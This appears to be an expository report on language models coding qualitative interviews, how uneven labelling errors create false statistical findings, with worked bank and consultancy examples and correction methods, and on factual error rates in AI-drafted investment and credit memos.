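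Marston and colleagues got much better results in April 2026. They tested 46 model configurations on 150 invented answers to a question about unmet needs in a refugee camp. The same model with a different amount of reasoning counted as a separate configuration. Two experienced coders labelled the main need in each answer, with an alpha of 0.938, and a lead researcher settled the few disagreements. Against the final labels, 32 configurations reached an alpha of at least 0.80, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922.

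Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.651 to 0.838. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, by contrast, reasoning pushed models toward the literal meaning of words such as "some". Choosing the main need among several may benefit more from working through the options than interpreting such words does.

The task was also easier than coding a long interview. Each answer got one label, nobody had to pick out passages, and the codebook had rules for difficult cases. Each model labelled every answer seven times, and the researchers used its most frequent choice. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to write the answers, which may be tidier than real speech. KoboToolbox, the data-collection platform that ran the test, offers AI coding and discloses that interest. A consultancy with hundreds of short replies to one survey question can probably expect results closer to these than to the Dutch ones. For hour-long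 interviews, the same scores would be surprising without a good deal of preparation.

### Inventing the themes

Themes that a model invents tend to be broad. Tearfund's expert wrote "joint engagement of men and women", which names something a charity could do again elsewhere, while GPT-4o produced "gender norms and equality". Wen and colleagues measured the similarity between the two sets of themes at 0.76 to 0.79, where 1 is the highest score, but two themes can score well because they concern the same topic. Staff found GPT-4o's themes useful for brainstorming but did not trust them on their own.

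Models may also emphasize different themes than human analysts do when reading the same interviews. Shanwetter Levit and Saban (2025), in *When investigator meets large language models*, compared three analyses of 33 interviews with cancer patients about their decisions. The investigators found mainly emotional and psychosocial themes, while the analyses by ChatGPT-4o and a Gemini 1.5 model emphasized structure, timing and logistics. Both accounts can be accurate, but a client who reads only the second kind of analysis of distributor interviews might conclude that distributors care about delivery dates and payment terms, without learning that several felt insulted.

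*Using large language models for narrative analysis* reports a more favorable result. Researchers from the market research company Ipsos and the University of Southampton first sorted 138 short stories about social media and food, written by people aged 13 to 25, into four narratives. In 2024 they then took Claude 3 Opus and GPT-o1 through the same steps. All four of Claude's narratives matched the human ones, as did three of GPT-o1's four.

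The match was not entirely independent, because the researchers asked Claude how it would combine two groups they had already merged themselves. They also judged the similarity themselves. Claude attached some excerpts to the wrong participants, an error that in the consultancy's report could attribute a small distributor's threat to the client's largest customer. Still, the work fell from about 64 hours by hand to 35 with Claude, including preparation and review. It took 12 hours with GPT-o1, because the team had already worked out the method.

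Models sometimes identify themes that people have set aside. In the Dutch study, both models made the "heroes" story a separate theme. The main researcher had played it down after earlier work on related material, and later described that choice as an example of how experience can create blind spots. The two models differed on the last theme, however, and a client would draw quite different conclusions from each version. Gemini's was a new crisis of staff shortages, as in the human analysis, whereas GPT-5's was the fading of the pandemic from the news.

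### Latent meaning and missing context

The Ipsos comparison counts the human label "control" and Claude's "facing temptation" as a match. Claude's label describes the events in the stories, in which someone sees a fast-food advertisement and either resists or gives in. The human label interprets what the stories are about. The same difference matters in strategy work. If a distributor says, "We read about the increase in the trade press," the label "communication" fits the literal statement. The latent meaning may be that the manufacturer doesn't value the relationship, which is a better clue to whether the distributor will leave.

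In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) had four experts compare human and model codes for 15 interviews with software engineers about well-being. Without knowing which were which, the experts preferred the models' codes 61% of the time. They also found that the models missed latent meanings and split the material into too many pieces. This was partly because the final prompt asked for "semantic" coding, which in this method means coding what people say explicitly. A consultancy that wants latent meanings should at least ask for them in the prompt.

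Even with detailed definitions, models in the humanitarian test had trouble recognizing implied needs. Marston and colleagues looked closely at 14 of the better configurations. Thirteen had difficulty with physical safety and 11 with income, both of which people often express indirectly. Six were weak at recognizing discrimination. If a clinic had turned someone away because of who they were, these models tended to choose "medical treatment", the service that the person didn't get. An aid organization might then send more medicine to a clinic that would still turn the person away. Some models coded answers as "education" merely because they mentioned children. None was strong at using "other" for needs that the codebook didn't cover, so counts by category will tend to miss needs that the codebook's writers didn't expect.

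Cutting a passage out of an interview can change its meaning. Suppose the interviewer asks, "And if the increase were 10%?" and the distributor replies, "Then we'd be gone by Christmas." A model that receives only the reply will probably label it "would leave", even though the planned increase is 5%. In the medical-education study, models made a related error by confusing hypothetical events with ones that people had experienced.

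Giving the model everything at once also has risks. In a first trial with all 31 Dutch articles together, GPT-5 skipped paragraphs and whole articles, and applied labels meant for nursing to passages about hotels and restaurants. It did better with one article at a time. For the consultancy, a sensible compromise is probably to give the model one complete interview at a time, including the interviewer's questions.

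### When people depart from their own codebook

All these comparisons treat the human labels as the standard, but people make mistakes too. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this problem while testing their coding tool, Muse, at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. On 11 well-defined codes from several public datasets, a combination of three models reached a kappa of 0.71 with the human coders. Codes that needed more interpretation, such as whether a tweet was offensive or favored Catalan independence, averaged only 0.23 in an earlier round with GPT-4o. For each code, the team generally chose the cut-off score that best fitted the human labels, so the tool might not do as well on a new project.

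The team then examined why Muse and the human coders disagreed on a set of Reddit posts about dieting and eating disorders. They sampled 50 false positives (labels that only Muse applied) and 50 false negatives (labels that only the human coders applied). The human coders had departed from their own codebook in 66% of the false positives and 74% of the false negatives. In a set of interviews about sustainability, the human coders had done so in 96% of 50 false positives.

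Muse wasn't necessarily right in all those cases, because one disagreement could have several causes. Vague definitions contributed to 80% of the false positives in the Reddit posts. For example, the codebook had one label for wanting to be thinner and another for losing weight, and many posts could fit both. Unexplained model errors contributed to 35% of the false positives.

The finding does weaken the case for treating human labels as the standard. A low kappa may partly reflect tired or inconsistent coders, and in the Reddit posts disagreements became somewhat more frequent over the last 200 documents. But the researchers who judged the disagreements could see the models' reasons, which may have made them more sympathetic to the models' labels. They also sampled only disagreements, so they would have missed any post that a model and a human coder had mislabelled in the same way.

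Judging the errors was also a hard coding task. The two experienced researchers who did it began with an average kappa of 0.11 and reached 0.91 only after several meetings about what the categories meant. A consultancy that wants to test a model should hold similar meetings first. Otherwise, it won't know whether a low kappa reflects the model's errors or unclear definitions.

Corrections can then improve the model's work. When Matveyenko and colleagues gave Muse four of its disagreements with the human coders as new examples in each round, kappa rose by 0.09 on average after six rounds. The gains were largest for vaguely defined codes and easily confused pairs of codes. Agreement did not improve for codes that depended on something outside the passage.

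## How labelling errors become false findings

Banks and consultancies often code interviews to compare groups. A bank may want to know whether farmers worry more than shopkeepers about repaying their loans, and a consultancy whether small distributors threaten to leave more often than large ones. A language model's labelling errors usually make a real difference look smaller if they affect both groups equally, but they can create a difference that doesn't exist if they mainly affect one group.

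### Sensitivity and specificity

Two rates describe a model's errors on a yes-or-no label. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model labels, and specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves unlabelled.

In an invented example, a bank interviews 200 shopkeepers and 200 farmers who have loans. In each group, 60 people (30%) are worried about repayment. The shopkeepers tend to say so directly, while the farmers say things like "We'll see what the harvest brings," which a language model often doesn't recognize as worry. The model correctly labels 90% of the worried shopkeepers and 60% of the worried farmers (its sensitivity). In both groups, it correctly labels 95% of the people who aren't worried (its specificity).

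| | Shopkeepers | Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly worried | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Worried, and labelled "worried" | 54 | 36 |
| Not worried, but labelled "worried" | 7 | 7 |
| All labelled "worried" | 61 (30.5%) | 43 (21.5%) |
| Correct labels | 187 (93.5%) | 169 (84.5%) |

The standard test divides the gap between the two measured rates by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

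z = (0.305 − 0.215) / √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.05,

where 0.26 is the measured rate for both groups together. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. This means that if the groups were really the same, the luck of whom the bank happened to interview would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time. The bank therefore reports that farmers worry less than shopkeepers, which is a false finding, and it may stop offering farmers payment holidays.

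The bank wouldn't catch the problem with the usual quality checks. The model labels 89% of the interviews correctly, and Cohen's kappa between its labels and the true ones is 0.73, which researchers would call substantial. More interviews would make the false finding look stronger, because the test accounts for chance in who is interviewed but not for labelling errors. With 2,000 people in each group and the same error rates, z would be about 6.5.

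Equal error rates can instead cause the bank to miss a real difference. Suppose the sensitivity is 75% for both groups, and 40% of the farmers and 30% of the shopkeepers are worried. With correct labels, z would be 2.10, and the bank would detect the difference. With the model's labels, the rates would be 33% and 26%, z would be 1.53, and the bank would miss it.

### Correcting the measured rates

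The measured rate combines the true cases that the model catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The corrected rate for the shopkeepers is (0.305 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.255 / 0.85 = 30%. For the farmers it is (0.215 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.165 / 0.55 = 30%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for models that grade other models' answers.

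The bank needs human labels from each group to measure sensitivity and specificity. If it pooled the groups, it would apply a sensitivity of 75% to everyone. The corrected rates would then be 36% for shopkeepers and 24% for farmers, and the false gap would grow from 9 points to 13.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem in a test where one model graded the answers of two others. On biology questions, the grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one of the two models. Using the same error rates for both could make the better model look worse, with apparent statistical confidence. Researchers often have to assume that error rates don't vary like this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs of items from scientific reviews and 91 of 94 dissimilar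 pairs. The study's correction for labelling errors assumes that those rates hold for all 65,704 pairs.

Small samples make the formula unreliable too. If the bank has people label 50 of the farmers' interviews, about 15 of those farmers will be worried, and the model would be expected to catch 9 of them. If by chance it catches only 7, the corrected rate will be 40% rather than 30%.

### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

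*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found that labelling errors in real interviews varied with the speaker. The study used 2,407 interviews about parents' hopes for their eldest child, conducted with Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, and with Bangladeshis living nearby. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews.

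The researchers then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and two versions of Llama 2 on 19 of the codes. Each prompt defined one code and gave four worked examples. Each model received one question and its answer, machine-translated into English, and had to explain its interpretation before choosing a label.

All three models applied most codes too often, and some codes far more than others. Secular hopes (such as living with dignity) came up about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in ChatGPT's.

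Ashwin and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT's errors were related to speakers' traits, such as refugee status, gender and education, and found a clear relationship for many of the codes. For example, by the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than their hosts did, and parents whose eldest child was a son did not differ significantly from other parents. A charity that relied on ChatGPT's labels would have found no significant difference between refugees and hosts, and would have wrongly concluded that these parents of sons had lower ambitions.

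They prefer to train a small statistical model for each code on the sociologists' labels. These models were right 96.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for ChatGPT and about 85% for the Llama models. The small models' errors varied with the speaker for only one of the 19 codes. Researchers need expert labels anyway to find out whether an LLM is biased, so they may as well use those labels to train a model.

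The comparison somewhat favors the small models because they were trained on hundreds of interviews coded by the same people who set the standard, while ChatGPT was given four examples per code. The LLMs are also long out of date. In the journal version, published online in 2025, Ashwin and colleagues add Llama 3 and still find that errors depend on the speaker, though they conclude only that a purpose-built model "may be preferable". A bank that records thousands of calls a year could train one, but a consultancy with twenty interviews would have too little data.

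Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* to show why overall accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of bias. They created 10,000 fictional patient records in which a drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other sets of labels were about 94% accurate but had most of their errors in one treatment group, and they gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

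Yang and Wang also relabelled the data from a published study of Russian state television. The human coders' labels showed that the channel linked Russian officials with good economic news more than with bad. Labels from gpt-oss-120B led to the same conclusion, but labels from two of the eight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, led to the opposite one. In a second study, of a reading program in American schools, scores from all eight models showed a benefit, but its estimated size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores.

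### How often model labels change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors lead to a wrong conclusion. It used 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets that already had reference labels, mostly assigned by people. One task was to mark sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. The team drew up 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts, such as Conservative manifestos, than in another, such as Labour manifestos.

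Eighteen models, from versions with about a billion parameters up to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. Baumann and colleagues tested every hypothesis with the reference labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it disagreed with the conclusion from the reference labels about whether there was a significant difference or about its direction.

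| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| False findings, when the reference labels showed no difference | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Missed findings, when they showed one | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Differences in the wrong direction, when they showed one | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Wrong conclusions overall | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The overall figure is half the sum of the other three, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The best models were wrong about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time, hardly better than the 53% that random labels produced. Larger models missed and reversed fewer real differences, but GPT-4o produced as many false findings as a model that was a tiny fraction of the size of the largest ones tested. Paying for a stronger model therefore doesn't guarantee that the differences a bank finds are more likely to be real.

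Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average. This matters to a lender that wants to know how many farmers need help, not just whether farmers need it more than shopkeepers do.

Baumann and colleagues found that results close to the threshold for significance were the least reliable, with error rates of up to about 70%. The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied greatly between tasks. More accurate labels lowered the risk, but on one task, labels that scored 96% on a common accuracy measure still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Agreement among the human coders did not predict the risk.

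Prompt detail and the use of examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the analysis could explain. But the analysis explained only 15% of all the variation, and it measured the effect of prompts separately from accuracy, so a better prompt could still help by making the labels more accurate.

The 31% figure should be treated with some caution. A second team of human coders would presumably also overturn some of the borderline results. The models could write no more than 20 tokens per answer, which left them no room to reason. In Marston and colleagues' test, reasoning considerably improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so their test was in one respect easier than coding ordinary interviews.

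### Getting the result one wants

Changing a prompt's wording has little effect on average, partly because a change can push results in either direction. Someone who wants a particular result can try several wordings and keep the one that produces it.

By choosing among the models and prompts already tested, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. They could also hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3%. Using only the seven best models, they could still produce about 70% of the possible false findings and hide about 68% of the real differences. A reader who saw only the chosen version could not tell that the result had been manipulated.

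False findings can also arise without intent to deceive. Suppose a consultant expects small distributors to threaten to leave more often than large ones. Her first prompt shows no difference, so she assumes the prompt is poor and rewrites it. She stops when the expected difference appears, because the prompt now seems to work. She might not have rewritten it if the first result had matched her expectation.

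Research on business texts leaves plenty of room for labelling errors to become false findings. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), small decisions such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of model changed results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The researchers recommend running several prompts and models, repeating each run, and reporting how much the results vary. They advise against using model labels where experts disagree about the right answer, or where an error would cost more than the labelling saves.

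A precaution that takes less work is for the consultant to settle the codebook, prompt and model before she sees any results split by distributor size. She can still correct the prompt after comparing the model's labels with her own on a few interviews, as long as she doesn't know which version of the prompt favors her theory.

### Tests with 2026 models

Two studies have tested newer models on related questions, though neither repeats Baumann and colleagues' experiment. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, used two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models judged which of 100 scientific peer reviews were AI-written, although all dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day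 about half the time.

They ran 20 models with 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In the first task, 23 combinations of model and settings called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written. None of these used the five newest models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but a model that always answered "human" would also have passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 11% to 13% of the reviews AI-written when it received ten at a time, and none when it received them one at a time. A bank that sends interviews in batches to save money should check whether batching changes the labels.

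In the diary task, 44 combinations chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The researchers calculated that, with only 100 diaries, a result would have to reach 59% to be significant. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold, with two of its settings.

When Thomas and colleagues ran the same settings on the next model released, 17 of the 23 false results in the first task and 32 of the 44 in the second disappeared. They therefore suggest that researchers publish their settings in advance and then run the analysis on the next suitable model. The median wait in their data would have been about ten days, short enough for some client projects.

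*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) makes a stronger case for the newer models. The three researchers labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave the same codebooks to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed with each other most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' agreement was only 0.28, and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44.

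People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the first seven tasks, the models matched one researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. A clearer codebook for one task raised agreement among the researchers from about 0.27 to 0.64 and helped most of the newer models too. As in the test of Muse, many apparent model errors may come from vague definitions.

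The human standard was low, however, because the researchers had deliberately not trained together or discussed difficult cases. A model can match people about as well as they match each other and still produce false findings. In the bank's example, the model was right 89% of the time, and the false finding came from how its errors were distributed.

### Correcting an estimate with a human-labelled sample

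The bank can correct its estimate without working out sensitivity and specificity. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a method called design-based supervised learning, in which people label a random sample of the texts and the analyst uses the model's errors there to adjust the whole result. In its simplest form, every text in the sample gets an adjusted value:

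adjusted value = model label + (human label − model label) / probability of being in the sample.

"Worried" counts as 1 and "not worried" as 0, and texts outside the sample keep the model's label. Suppose people label 50 of the 200 farmers' interviews, so each interview has a one in four chance of being chosen. They find 6 worried farmers whom the model missed and 2 whom it wrongly labelled "worried". Each error stands for four among the 200 interviews, so the model's count of 43 is corrected to 43 + 4 × (6 − 2) = 59, or 29.5%. The full method can also correct regressions, which estimate the effect of several factors at once.

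The method works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the human labels are right and the analyst knows each text's chance of selection. The bank may sample difficult interviews more heavily, but the method fails if a reviewer just picks the ones that look odd. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) adds that people should label texts within each group being compared, without knowing the outcome under study. If a reviewer knows that a farmer later defaulted, "We'll see what the harvest brings" will sound more worried than it did at the time.

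The correction widens the margin of error. If people labelled all 400 interviews in the bank's example, the margin for the difference between farmers and shopkeepers would be about 9 percentage points either way. With 50 human labels in each group and the correction, it would be about 14 points, and with those 100 human labels alone, about 18. A real difference of 10 points would just exceed the margin in the first case and would probably be missed in the other two. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) suggests recovering some precision by using the probability the model gives to each label instead of only its final choice.

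Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in their 37 tasks. Without a correction, analyses that mixed human and model labels produced false findings in 30% to 38% of the cases where no difference existed. One correction method cut this rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. But the corrections raised the rate of missed findings by up to 60 percentage points.

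In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the best approach on average was to collect 1,000 human labels and ignore the model, though this still led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. Even 100 human labels alone kept false findings to around 10%. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could help. The correction performs better in the bank's example, probably because the bank's model is more accurate than many of those they tested.

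Which error to avoid depends on how the bank will use the result. If it is deciding which borrowers to call, an uncorrected comparison may be good enough, since a false finding leads to some unnecessary phone calls. If it is about to change its lending terms for all farmers, it should correct the estimate and accept that it may miss a small difference.

With only twenty interviews, the consultancy doesn't need a sample, because one person can relabel them all in a day or two. But some answers have no single right label, and Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range in such cases. The analyst counts all the unclear answers as "no" for the lower end and as "yes" for the upper end. Disagreement between several models can help the analyst find the unclear answers. If 5 of the 14 distributors under "would stay" gave answers like "ask me again after the summer", and the other six interviewees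 clearly would not stay, the consultancy's slide should give the number who would stay as 9 to 14 of the 20.

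## Factual errors in credit and investment memos

A board can check a figure such as "9 to 14 of the 20" by recounting the distributors. A memo is harder to check because it contains dozens of statements about sales, debts, contracts and dates, and a decision may depend on any of them.

### From the documents to the memo

For a memo on a listed company, the system starts with annual and quarterly reports, the earnings press release and perhaps a transcript of the earnings call. For a private borrower, it starts with the loan file. The model extracts figures, calculates how they changed from an earlier period and writes the accompanying text. In commercial lending, Mao and colleagues also list covenant extraction, industry research and comparisons with similar firms as tasks.

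Each statement depends on the choice of document, row, period and definition of the measure. A reader would see nothing odd in the sentence "Operating profit rose 6% to €212,000" in the pallet maker's memo, even if the true figure were €121,000.

Some errors show up as contradictions within the memo. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a JPMorgan study, describes an AI-written report that assumed a bank's revenue would grow by 8% a year. The report's table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion in 2022 to $250 billion in 2029, which is 9.9% a year. But many wrong figures contradict nothing else in the memo, so the reader can't tell which of fifty statements to look up.

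In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out that professionals reviewing AI output tend to concentrate on the parts marked as uncertain. A memo usually has no such marks. They also examined templates that the AI company Anthropic publishes for financial work, including one that drafts notes on company earnings. The templates leave the draft for an analyst to sign off, but include no systematic check of each claim against the source documents.

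### 1,440 memos on public companies

Luo's team measured how often such memos are wrong. They tested four agents, meaning models with the software that gives them files and instructions: Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash. Each agent wrote a memo on each of 30 large public companies, including Apple, Boeing and Walmart, for each of the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025, for a total of 1,440 memos. These were investment memos, but credit memos use much the same figures for sales, profit and cash.

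For each memo, the agent received only the company's official documents for that quarter. It had to write 900 to 1,200 words and a table of key figures, without outside knowledge, ratings or price targets. A memo cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.5 and about 4 cents with Qwen.

A program then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with the same documents. It marked a claim as refuted only if it found evidence on the same company, period and measure that directly contradicted the claim.

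| | Codex | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per memo | 63.2 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 53.3 |
| Refuted claims | 1.77% | 1.28% | 1.17% | 1.19% |
| Memos with at least one refuted claim | 36.94% | 40.56% | 40.28% | 41.11% |
| Refuted claims per affected memo | 3.02 | 1.57 | 1.41 | 1.54 |

Roughly four memos in ten contained at least one refuted claim, even though the error rate was only between 1% and 2%. A credit committee reads whole memos, so the rate per memo is closer to what it needs to know.

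### The chance of at least one error

Suppose every claim has the same probability p of being wrong, so it is right with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim makes another no more or less likely, the probability that all n claims in a memo are right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one error is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

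For Claude, with p = 0.0128 and n = 49.8, the formula gives about 47%, but the team observed 40.56%. It is also a little too high for DeepSeek (43%) and Qwen (47%). For Codex, with p = 0.0177 and n = 63.2, it gives about 68%, nearly twice the observed 36.94%.

Much of the gap arises because errors cluster. Codex averaged 1.12 refuted claims per memo, but the affected memos averaged 3.02 each, so about 37% of memos were affected (1.12 / 3.02). If the errors had been independent, they would have affected 68% of memos, with about 1.7 in each. Twenty-five Codex memos had six or more refuted claims, while no other agent produced more than one such memo.

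Errors cluster partly because memos repeat figures. A memo may give the same figure in its summary, main text, table and conclusion, and each mention counts as a claim. The program refuted 7 of the 47 claims in Codex's memo on Home Depot for the last quarter of its 2024 financial year, but those seven claims concern only four facts. An analyst who finds a wrong figure should therefore look for it elsewhere in the memo and trust the rest of the memo less.

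Under the formula, p would have to be roughly 0.1% for 95% of 50-claim memos to be free of errors. Credit memos can be much longer. With 200 claims and an error rate of 1.2%, the formula gives a 91% chance of at least one error. Clustering would lower that figure, but a bank should still expect errors in many of its long memos.

### Time, unit, context and concept

The program recorded whether the documents contradicted a claim, but not how the error came about. Luo and colleagues therefore asked an investment practitioner to closely compare individual memos from three of the agents (not Qwen) with their sources. The reading turned up four patterns, which can overlap, but nobody counted how often each occurred.

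A memo contains a time error when it includes information from outside the period it covers or gives a wrong date. A model's training data may include a merger that went through in 2024, and the model may then mention the merger as a fact in a memo on 2023. In the pallet maker's case, a memo on the 2025 accounts might treat an overdraft as repaid when the owner repaid it only in March 2026. Haque and colleagues found a wrong date in a report that had the UK competition authority closing an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, while the government page cited in the report gave the date as 3 November.

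A unit error is any figure with the wrong value or direction, including but not limited to a confusion of thousands with millions. For example, writing that sales rose by 4% when they fell by 4% is a unit error. An analyst would probably notice a figure a thousand times too large, but not a missing minus sign.

In a context error, the model uses the right document but takes the wrong part of it, for instance by swapping two neighbouring rows in a table of forecasts. An earlier loan's covenants confused Voboril's prototype in a similar way. The Home Depot memo uses full-year sales figures of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines in a paragraph about a single quarter, in which the whole company sold $39.7 billion.

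A model makes a concept error when it treats two different measures as one. Luo's team gives the example of confusing operating cash flow, the cash a business generates from its normal activity, with free cash flow, which is what remains after investment in buildings and machines. In *FinReasoning* (2026), experts who reviewed financial text from five other models found misused terms, as well as factual errors and faulty logic.

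A concept error can reverse a credit decision. Suppose the pallet maker has an operating cash flow of €130,000 a year and spends €60,000 of it on replacing worn machines. That leaves €70,000 to cover loan payments of €90,000, a ratio of 0.78, which is below the bank's minimum of 1.2. If the memo uses operating cash flow instead, the ratio is 1.44 and the loan passes. Operating cash flow is normally larger than the cash left after replacing machines, so this mistake tends to cause bad approvals rather than wrong rejections.

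Whether another error matters depends on where the figure is used and how close the borrower is to the limit. With the same payments and minimum, a firm needs €108,000 in available cash. If the memo gives €115,000, an overstatement of 7% is enough to hide a shortfall. If it gives €200,000, the overstatement would have to be 85%. Unit errors can change the result in either direction. Context errors are most dangerous in lists of covenants and collateral, where the wrong row may describe another loan or property. Time errors matter most when a firm's position is changing quickly, which is often why it wants to borrow. Many other wrong figures, such as a shop's sales per square metre, would rarely affect the decision.

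### False statements that a figure is "not disclosed"

Of Codex's 402 refuted claims, 132 were statements that a figure was not disclosed when the company had published it. Qwen made this mistake twice, and the other two agents never did. The prompt instructed all four agents to write that information was not disclosed rather than guess. This is a sensible rule against invented figures, but it leaves readers of the memo unable to tell a failed search from a real gap in the documents.

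Three sections of the Home Depot memo list comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the press release gives an increase of 0.8%. Comparable sales largely exclude the effect of acquisitions and new stores. Total sales rose 14.1%, so a lender who saw both numbers would know that little of the growth came from existing stores. A reader of the memo sees only the 14.1%, and the repetition of "not disclosed" makes the error look like a confirmed fact.

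In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models look for debt covenants with a numerical threshold, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. The models read selected passages from 15,600 annual reports of American companies, including any attached loan contracts. Two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read a sample of the reports in full, and Gun settled the cases on which they disagreed.

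When all four models found a threshold, they were nearly always right (138 of 140 sampled reports). When all four found none, about 5% of the reports contained one (margin of error 2.5% to 9.2%). All four models missed the threshold in about one in eight of the reports that had one. A lender that ran several models and sent only their disagreements to a person would not catch these errors.

Gun traced all 16 of the misses in the main sample to rules that the four models shared:

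- In five cases, the search step had not selected the passage with the clause.
- In eight, the prompt had not asked for that kind of clause.
- In two, the threshold was a formula, and the system counted only plain numbers.
- In one, all four models extracted the right ratio, but the sentence ran across a page break. The system could not match their quotations to the text, so it discarded all four answers.

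The 5% includes some unusual clauses. The figure is about 1% if we count only ordinary clauses, which set a ratio that the borrower must meet at every test date. Most of these errors came from the instructions and the software around the model, so a better model would not have fixed them.

Gun's companion study, *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), offers a rule for such systems: "Failure is not absence." Voboril's prototype shows why a bank needs this rule. Most of its 25 "missing information" results came from references to other documents that the model couldn't open, so the information may well have existed. A memo would be more useful if it listed the documents the system searched and those it could not read.

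If an analyst takes "No existing covenants disclosed" in the pallet maker's memo to mean that there are none, the bank may lend to a firm whose other lender can demand its money back as soon as the firm breaches a required financial ratio. Calling the borrower to check would take the analyst only a little time.

### How far to trust the error rates

The figure of four in ten includes every memo with at least one refuted claim, however minor. Luo and colleagues describe the measure as a reason to check a memo, and did not grade how serious the errors were. Two of the seven refuted claims in the Home Depot memo concern sales per square foot of shop space.

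People reviewed 200 of the refuted labels, 50 for each agent, and confirmed 188 (94%). If 6% of all refuted labels are wrong, the share of memos with a real error probably falls by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

The program may miss more errors than it wrongly flags. It fully verified only 37% to 47% of each agent's claims and partly verified another 27% to 42%. Between 5% and 11% were checkable but unresolved, including some claims about later events. In the Home Depot memo, the program marked "no listed driver declined" as partly verified, although decor sales fell by 0.3% according to the previous sentence. The table lists an operating cash flow of $19.8 billion beside the quarter's sales of $39.7 billion. The cash flow figure is for the full year, but the program marked it as verified.

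An audit of the "verified" labels would show how common such cases are. Luo's team describes an audit of 500 sampled claims, but the November 2026 version of the paper has placeholders for most of its results. Until they publish those numbers, the share of refuted claims is better read as a conservative count of clear contradictions than as the full error rate.

The study also includes no memos written by people. Haque and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check professional analysts' reports against the web. It marked 4.72% of the claims in one firm's reports as errors and 2.32% in another's, although the second firm's percentages don't add up to 100%. Many of these "errors" came from rounding or conflicting sources. For example, one report put a takeover price at $6 billion, while a press release put it at $6.5 billion. Haque's check differs too much from Luo's for the results to be compared, but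 it gives no reason to think that memos by people are free of mistakes.

### A private borrower's file

Large public companies publish their results in a regular format, with standard definitions and audited annual accounts. The pallet maker's file may instead contain a scanned tax return, a spreadsheet from the finance manager and a lease with handwritten changes. Its accounts and tax return may legitimately show different profits. A model can more easily take a figure from the wrong row or mix up two measures in such a file, so the error rate could well be higher than in Luo's test.

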